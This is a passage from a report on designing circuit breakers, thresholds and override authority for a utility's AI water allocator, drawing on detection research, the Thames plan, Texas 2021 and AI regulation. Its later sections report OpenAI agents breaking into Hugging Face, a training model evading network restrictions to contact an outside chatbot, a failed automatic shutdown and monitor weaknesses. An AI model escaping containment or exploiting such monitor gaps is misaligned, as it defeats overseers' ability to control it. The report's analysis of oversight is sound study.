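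*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring over several time periods because some changes are sudden, like a lighting failure in a warehouse, and others are slow, like plants growing around a farm robot. The utility could compare the past hour and the past month with the training data. As long as the training data stays the reference, a slow drift increases the distance from it, whereas a rolling average would absorb the drift.

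No detector can recognise everything unfamiliar. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that detection is impossible under several sets of conditions, though some of these may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that it can be impossible even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. For example, records might contain days at 25 and 27 degrees but none at 26. The gap might be chance, or 26 degrees might belong to a situation the AI has never encountered, and a finite set of records fits both explanations.

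Detection becomes possible with an extra assumption, such as a minimum distance between familiar conditions and unfamiliar ones. If that distance were two degrees, 26 degrees would have to be familiar, because it is one degree from a recorded day. The utility can't check such an assumption for conditions it has never seen. Like any other indicator, a detector also can't respond to a danger that none of its inputs measure.

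### Tripping on a forecast

A predictive trip simulates the next few hours and acts if the simulated system crosses a physical limit. Suppose the tank holds 1,800 cubic metres and will lose 100, 300, 600 and 600 over the next four hours. It will then hold 200, half of what the hospital needs. A breaker set to trip at 1,000 would trip after three hours, at 800, which is too late because the pumps need another hour to catch up. A correct simulation would show the problem at the start.

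The simulation is only as good as its demand forecast. If the forecast is 150 cubic metres an hour too low, the average for a dangerous hour, the simulated tank ends the four hours with 800 cubic metres instead of 200 and the breaker doesn't trip. The utility can add an allowance $m$ for each hour ahead, and trip if the simulated volume $\hat{V}_{t+h}$ at any hour $h$ satisfies

$$\hat{V}_{t+h} < 400 + 60 + m\,h$$

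where 60 is the gauge error. With $m = 150$, the limit four hours ahead is 1,060, and the breaker trips correctly. But it would also trip on an ordinary night when the AI planned to run the tank down to 1,000 before refilling it with cheap electricity. Looking further ahead gives more warning and requires a larger allowance, which causes more false trips.

*A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) proposes a more developed version. Like Simplex, it checks that each action would still leave a safe fallback possible. The filter assumes a known bound on its model's error. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) point out in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even small departures from such assumptions can make the filter fail. They add a calculation that always has a solution and steers the system back towards the region where the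 filter works.

Cao and Bansal's system measures model error at each step by comparing the model's prediction with what the robot's sensors then showed. It uses the adaptive conformal update to turn recent errors into a radius. It then searches for the most dangerous state within that radius of the next prediction, and hands control to a safe policy if that state is too dangerous. A cap on the radius keeps the search out of meaningless states. In the slippery-patch simulation, the error rose as soon as the car sped up, and the system steered it away from the obstacle in time.

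Cao and Bansal also tested their method on replayed movements of a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the model received out-of-date camera images, their method rescued twice as many failing throws as the best alternative. Its checks took about 40 milliseconds a step, compared with 17–18 for the alternatives, but the difference would not matter to a breaker with hourly readings. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method only reacts to errors and gives no formal guarantee of safety. Its statistical bound also assumes that operation resembles the calibration data, but the safety interventions can make the two differ.

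At the utility, the breaker could compare each hour's predicted tank level with the measured one and increase $m$ after a large error. Its demand forecast should not come from the AI. The highest draw on record for that hour of the week would be a crude forecast, but it would not repeat the AI's mistakes.

### Revising on a schedule

People can also adapt a threshold without machine learning, by deciding in advance when to review it. An expiry date forces a decision at a set time, as in the Colorado River rules that cover only 2027 and 2028. A *signpost* is a measurement that can prompt an earlier decision. Planners of water and flood defences combine the two in *adaptive policy pathways*, which set out several possible sequences of action and the signs that would justify switching between them.

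One example is London's 2012 plan for tidal flooding, which covers the river walls and the Thames Barrier, a row of gates that closes against high tides. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) describes checks every five years, after which planners can switch to another pathway if projections get much worse. In the first check, the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) found that the sea had risen by about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than projected.

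By the ten-year review, sea levels were rising about as fast as the plan had projected. According to *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023), this gave no reason to change the 2070 date for replacing the barrier. But the barrier was closing more often, which suggested that the defences upstream might need raising before 2065. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* then brought that deadline forward from 2065 to 2050, and the decision on the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040. In its press release, the agency attributed the earlier dates to accelerating sea-level rise and better climate models, so the closures were probably only part of the reason.

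The number of closures is a useful signpost because it measures how much the protection is used. For the utility, the equivalent would be the number of hours the fallback had to run.

A revision has to begin early enough to take effect. If a wall can cope with another 300 millimetres of sea-level rise, the sea rises by 4.5 millimetres a year and a new wall takes 15 years to build, work has to start when

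$$300 - 15 \times 4.5 = 232.5$$

millimetres of the rise have occurred. This is the tank's trip-level calculation with years in place of hours, and it is just as sensitive to the assumed rate. At nine millimetres a year, work would have to start at 165.

A scheduled review can't respond to a heatwave, and it can also fail because nobody acts on it. The *TE2100 Advisory Group letter to the Secretary of State* asked the government to give the Thames Estuary 2100 plan legal force in local planning and to find long-term funding for it. The Thames case shows that a review can change the dates in a plan, but most of the construction planned for those dates is still decades away.

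### Comparing the methods

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the examples above, not measurements.

| Method | Speed | Ease of audit | Resistance to slow drift | Resistance to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Acts when the reading crosses the line | High: one number to check | Good, but the number can go out of date | Fair: an attacker has to falsify the reading |
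| Rolling threshold | Fast for sudden changes | Medium: needs the recent readings | Poor: the line moves with the drift | Poor: small daily changes move the line |
| Adaptive conformal | Fast at first, slower after several high readings | Medium: needs the full history of updates | Poor: aims for the same trip rate whatever happens | Poor: a few false high readings raise the line |
| Unfamiliar-input detector | Can act before any harm | Low if it uses a neural network | Fair if the training data stays the reference | Fair: an attacker can imitate familiar data |
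| Predictive trip | Can act hours ahead | Medium: needs a rerun of the simulation | Poor unless someone checks the model's errors | Fair: depends on who supplies the forecast |
| Scheduled revision | Months or years | High if reviewers record their reasons | Good if they compare with the original data | Good against false readings, weaker against pressure |

The fast adaptive methods are weakest against slow drift, which a scheduled review handles well. This is a good reason to combine them, provided a failure in one can't weaken another.

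### A layered design for the utility

The outer layer is a fixed physical limit. When the tank falls to 1,000 cubic metres or the pressure at the hospital gets too low, the breaker switches the pumps to the simple rule that runs them all. The breaker has its own float switch and pressure sensor, and neither the AI nor any adaptive software can change its settings.

The inner layer is an adaptive warning that could combine an adaptive conformal threshold on forecast errors, a measure of distance from the training data and a simulation of the next few hours. When any of these crosses its threshold, the utility alerts an operator and makes the AI keep at least 2,000 cubic metres in the tank for the next day. The warning can make the system more cautious than the outer limit requires, but never less. If $\alpha_t$ fell below zero and the conformal threshold became infinite, the town would lose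 that warning signal, but the breaker would still protect it.

The inner layer can be sensitive because a false warning does little harm. Suppose keeping more water in the tank for a day does a tenth as much harm as a full false trip. A missed dangerous hour is then 500 times as bad as a false warning, and the cost rule gives a threshold of 1.73, which produces about one false warning a day. If the extra water prevented harm as reliably as a full trip, yearly losses would be about 81, compared with 190 for the original breaker. If it worked in fewer than about 72% of the dangerous hours that set off a warning, this threshold would do worse than the original breaker. The utility should therefore test how much the extra water helps before relying on it.

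To catch slow changes, the utility adds a cumulative sum whose reference is set from the first months of operation and stays fixed until somebody approves a new one. If forecast errors rose by a tenth of a standard deviation a day, the conformal threshold would rise with them, but the cumulative sum would trip on about day 15. This would only trigger a review, because the cause might be a faulty meter or just a new housing estate.

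The last part is a yearly review before summer. Reviewers recalculate the trip level from the latest drain rates and compare the AI's behaviour with the original records, not just with last year's. Signposts for an earlier review might include a usual drain rate above 270 cubic metres an hour (the most that the trip level's margin covers), a second trip of the outer limit within a year, or a retrained AI.

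The utility also has to decide what happens if the date passes without a review. A better default than keeping the old settings or letting them expire is to restrict the AI further, requiring it to keep 2,000 cubic metres in the tank every day until the review is complete. The higher electricity bill would give the utility a reason to finish the review. Keeping the old settings would mean that missing the date had no consequence, and letting them expire would leave the town without the breaker's protection.

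## Who sets the threshold, who bears the cuts and who may override

Whoever carries out the utility's yearly review will need values for $C_F$ and $C_M$, the costs of a false trip and a missed trip, which no instrument measures. Engineers can estimate how often each error happens, but how bad it is depends on who runs short of water or power and how much that person's shortage counts.

Suppose the breaker closes the farms' valves when it trips. A false trip then harms the farmers, and a missed trip harms the hospital. The threshold of 2.50 was based on the assumption that a missed trip is 50 times as bad as a false one. If the farmers convince the utility that their losses from a cut are five times as large as assumed, the ratio drops to 10 and the threshold rises to 3.03. The farms then lose water by mistake less often, but the breaker misses about half of the dangerous hours instead of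 a third. If the hospital instead convinces the utility that its losses are ten times as large as assumed, the threshold falls to 1.73 and the farms lose water by mistake about once a day. Each threshold is the best one for the losses assumed, so calculating it can't settle the dispute over how large those losses are.

Measuring losses in money still leaves the utility to decide who should bear the cuts. Economists estimate the *value of lost load*, the amount users would pay to avoid losing a unit of supply. If households in a rich district would pay 4 per cubic metre and those in a poor district only 2, because they have less money, a rule that minimises the total monetary loss will cut off the poor district first in every shortage. The utility could instead rotate the cuts or guarantee every household a minimum. If it never discusses the question, the rule already in its software will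 apply.

### Texas in February 2021

During a severe winter storm in February 2021, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, ordered the largest controlled load shedding in US history. At the peak, Texas utilities had disconnected 20,000 megawatts of demand, and the cuts lasted almost three days. People made the cuts by following written rules, without machine learning. The state health department later attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

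The official account is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central United States* (2021), by staff of NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the US transmission grid. It explains that not shedding load would have been worse. The frequency had been below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes, and after nine minutes power stations could have started to disconnect, which might have blacked out the whole Texas grid.

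During the Texas blackouts of February 2021, some of the power cuts fell on facilities that supplied gas to power stations. Most of the gas production and processing facilities that investigators surveyed were not on the utilities' lists of critical users and had no other protection from load shedding. *The Timeline and Events of the February 2021 Texas Electric Grid Blackouts* (King, Rhodes and colleagues, 2021) found that 67 electricity meters in the power stations' fuel supply chain were enrolled in a programme that paid users to switch off in an emergency.

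Cuts like these feed on themselves. If the initial shortage is $D$ and each gigawatt of load shedding stops $g$ gigawatts of generation by interrupting its fuel, the total that has to be shed is

$$S = \frac{D}{1-g}$$

With a shortage of 10 gigawatts and $g$ at 0.2, that is 12.5 gigawatts. The value of $g$ in Texas is unknown. The loop made the shortage worse but didn't start it. The investigators attributed over two fifths of the lost gas production to freezing weather and just over a fifth to power failures, some of which came from fallen lines rather than load shedding.

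Protecting more users would have broken the loop, but it would also have left fewer to share the cuts. If a fraction $s$ of demand is protected and a fraction $c$ of all demand has to be cut, each unprotected user is without power for an average of

$$\frac{c}{1-s}$$

of the time. When a quarter of demand has to go, protecting 40% of it leaves everyone else without power for 42% of the time. Protecting 70% raises this to 83%, and there is hardly anything left to rotate. Texas utilities ran into this limit. They had to cut so much that many couldn't rotate the outages, and some neighbourhoods were without power for days. In a University of Houston survey, 69% of Texans said that they had lost power at some point, for an average of 42 hours, so nearly a third never lost it at all.

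*Frozen Out in Texas* (Carvallo, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) used satellite images of lights at night to identify which areas had lost power. Areas with a large share of minority residents were more than four times as likely to lose power as predominantly white areas, and differences in income did not explain the gap. Satellite images can't distinguish a deliberate cut from a fallen line, and the study doesn't show that anybody chose those areas because of who lived there. The pattern could arise if protected users such as hospitals were concentrated on circuits elsewhere. It would still be unfair, and a breaker that measured only total megawatts would not have detected it.

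Texas passed laws in 2021 that require its regulators to identify critical gas facilities. The hypothetical utility should draw up its own list by tracing what each protected user depends on, because a hospital on the list can still lose water if the electricity supplier disconnects the pumping station that serves it.

### Three candidates for setting the number

The utility knows its pumps and tanks better than anyone, and it can change a threshold within a day. It also gains from setting the threshold too high. Suppose it pays the full cost of every false trip but only a fifth of the harm from a missed one, because the hospital and the town bear the rest. From its point of view $C_M$ is 10, and its best threshold is 3.03. Compared with a threshold of 2.50, this reduces the utility's own losses by about 26 a year and increases everyone else's by roughly 70. Nobody at the utility has to be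 dishonest for this to happen. The cost of extra pumping appears in its accounts every month, and most of the harm to the hospital never does. (AmerenUE was in a similar position at Taum Sauk.)

A regulator doesn't profit from the pumping schedule, but it may set the threshold too low because the public will blame it far more for one hospital that runs out of water than for 300 needless cuts to farms. It also moves slowly and depends on the utility for data.

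Users know best how much a shortage would harm them, but each has a reason to exaggerate. A cheaper tariff for farms that agree to be cut first would encourage honesty, because only those that can wait would accept it. However, such a contract accounts only for harm to the signer. The gas sites in the Texas programme had agreed to switch off, but the people who needed the power stations had no say. Farmers and hospitals also tend to be better organised than tenants, so a public consultation could reproduce the bias of a complaint counter.

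A public body and the utility's engineers should probably split the decision. The public body, after hearing from users, would set the relative costs and the list of protected users. The engineers would use these to calculate the threshold, then publish it with their assumptions. Sharma and Pursiainen describe a similar arrangement, "human-in-command", in which people define the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds and the AI works only within them. They recommend it mainly for crises, but a breaker may have to act within seconds, so people have to settle beforehand whose shortage counts.

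The regulator could also charge the utility for the harm from missed trips, which would move the utility's own best threshold back towards 2.50. The utility would then have a reason to hide missed trips, so somebody else would have to keep the records.

### Authority to suspend and reset

Perez begins with a simple example, the red stop button beside an escalator, which anyone may press. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. People walked past for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. Giving everyone the power to stop a machine doesn't ensure that anyone will use it. A needless stop can also injure riders.

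Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify 1,213 incidents to find out how often people stop harmful AI systems. In about 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, people usually lacked the legal authority, or an institution to exercise it, when the harm was economic or social. When the harm was physical or involved an AI agent, they usually lacked the technical means. A system that allocates water can do physical harm, so this suggests that a utility should build the off switch before debating who may use it. The percentages are rough because the incidents are public reports rather than a random sample, and language models classified them.

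At the utility, the authority required for an action should depend on how much harm the action would do if taken by mistake. Handing the pumps to the fallback uses a little extra electricity, while suspending the breaker leaves the town unprotected. Authority could be divided as follows.

| Action | Who may take it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hand the pumps to the fallback | Any operator on shift | None, and no penalty for a false alarm |
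| Return control to the AI after a trip | An engineer who doesn't answer for the electricity bill | A written cause for the trip |
| Suspend the breaker | Two people, one of them from outside the control room | Expires after eight hours, and the fallback runs meanwhile |
| Change the threshold or the list of protected users | The utility, with the regulator's approval | Publication of the old and new values |

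A small utility may not have enough staff for the second and third rows at night. It could pay a neighbouring utility to provide the second person by telephone.

Every override should leave a record of who ordered it, the reading and threshold at the time, the reason, and when the override ends. At Taum Sauk, investigators could not establish when or why the company had raised the backup probes. The breaker's software can write most of the record automatically, and the record should go straight to someone outside the utility so that nobody can edit it after an accident.

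### Rules in force and on the way in December 2026

The EU's AI Act is the broadest law that bears on these questions. As Sharma and Pursiainen explain, it classifies AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity as high-risk. It allows these systems to run fully automatically, but they must be designed so that people can oversee them. Where relevant, they also need built-in limits that the AI can't override, and overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

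These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect six days earlier, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for safety components in water and electricity is December 2, 2027.

It is uncertain whether the duties would cover the hypothetical utility's AI. The Act as adopted in 2024 defines a safety component partly as one whose failure endangers people's health or safety, which fits an allocator that could leave a hospital without water. But its introductory recitals describe the safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but aren't necessary for it to function, such as water-pressure monitoring. On that reading, the Act would cover a breaker that used AI but perhaps not the allocator itself.

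The Act has two further gaps for utilities. It requires many providers of public services to assess how a high-risk system will affect people's fundamental rights, but it exempts critical infrastructure, so a water utility doesn't have to examine which groups its AI would leave short of water. It also lets operators delete automatic logs after six months, so if the breaker trips once in three years, the log of one trip will usually be gone before the next.

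The newest US federal rules concern large users of electricity. NERC's reliability standards have not applied to data centres, so data centre operators chose their own trip settings before the mass disconnections in Virginia. On July 16, 2026, FERC ordered NERC to define "computational loads" and write the first enforceable standards for them by December 31. PJM quotes FERC as demanding "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". NERC submitted its proposal in November but left the minimum ride-through requirements to 2027.

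The FERC order addresses the same conflict of interest between the owner who picks a trip setting and everyone else on the grid, though it doesn't regulate allocators, whether or not they use machine learning. Grid operators had the same trouble with wind and solar plants that disconnected too readily, and PJM responded in 2019 with a voluntary guideline.

According to Perez, state AI laws generally impose duties to report, assess or disclose and don't give anyone the power to halt a system. Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) requires a risk-management policy, based on a recognised framework, from anyone who deploys AI to control critical infrastructure. The AI Act, the FERC order and the Montana law set no threshold for an allocator and don't specify how to weigh a farm's needs against a hospital's.

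### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

AI companies face a similar problem when they train and test models that might attack other computers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure OpenAI adopted after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every word or fragment it produces, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a detection. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing used by the monitored activity.

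OpenAI described the procedure in a letter to members of Congress on September 2. Digital Trends reports that the company eventually wants monitoring systems to shut down activity by themselves. Only that eventual version would be a circuit breaker, because the 30-minute rule is an alarm with a deadline.

The rule makes a pause the default, so anyone who wants to continue has to produce the evidence. A utility could apply the same rule to resets. But applying it to every trip would be demanding, because about nine in ten trips at the utility's threshold are false, and staff would have half an hour to show that each of those was false.

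An incident tested the procedure on September 20, when a model in training found a way around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* adds that the monitor had rated some similar cases as less severe than it should have. In some cases, an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for had been taken as a sign that its requests hadn't reached the outside service, when they had. Training resumed on October 1 with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's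 *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

In November OpenAI announced a faster way to carry out a stop. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every research job now has an identification number, which the software running the models uses to check with a central service that the job still has permission to continue. Once a person or a monitoring system withdraws permission, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. The job's own program may keep running, but it can't get anything further from the model, so the stop doesn't depend on that program shutting itself down. If the central service fails, the system refuses all requests. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system or how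 many of the stops were false alarms.

The 35 seconds begin only after the decision to stop. If the alert comes after 30 minutes and the staff use their full 30 minutes, the whole process takes about an hour. On the morning when demand surged, an operator with a half-full tank had 50 minutes to start the pumps, and on a falling grid there may be two seconds. Refusing every request is safe for a training run because research can wait. The water supply can't, so a utility that refused every request would need a fallback ready to take over the pumps.

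OpenAI sets its own threshold, employs the people who respond and keeps the records. When 31 members of Congress asked for the internal logs of the July incident, OpenAI did not supply them. Casar, who led the request, called the refusal "deeply concerning". There may be good security reasons to keep such logs private, but an outside body could still inspect them in confidence, as a regulator could at the utility.

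### Kill switches and borrowed models

Several bills in Congress would require ways to stop AI. All are aimed at the developers of powerful models or at AI agents in general. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down systems that might cause catastrophic damage. According to The Next Web (2026), the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after certain incidents, and the bill was still in committee in early September. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* lists two other bills from that month. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency write standards for controlling agents. A separate Senate version of the AI Emergency Button Act failed to get fast-track approval. In Britain, a member of Parliament has proposed letting the government shut down an AI system, or the data centre running it, if it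 has been compromised and is likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale.

If a utility's allocator queries one of these models over the internet, an order meant to protect infrastructure could stop the allocator too. In June 2026, a US directive barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone. According to an Axios headline cited by Perez, it had only 90 minutes to comply. Full access returned on July 1, almost three weeks later.

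Customers had little protection. Mondaq quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which let the company suspend a service that the law prohibits, without liability for the consequences. The supplier can switch the model off remotely even if it runs in a data centre in the customer's own country.

An AI supplier's own safeguards can also stop an individual utility's allocator. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the monitor on its Astra model may sometimes stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. Users of the company's own applications may be asked to review the action and continue, but for software that connects directly, "the task will stop". An allocator runs day and night and would connect directly, so the monitor would in effect be a second breaker, with a threshold that the utility didn't choose and can't see.

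Probably few allocators depend on such models today. Scheduling pumps doesn't require a general-purpose chatbot, and the small pre-trained models that CISA and its partners describe can run on local equipment. A utility that does rely on an outside model should treat losing it as a trip and switch to the fallback as soon as an expected answer fails to arrive. It should also rehearse running on the fallback for three weeks, because a timetable that works for one night may fail over most of June.
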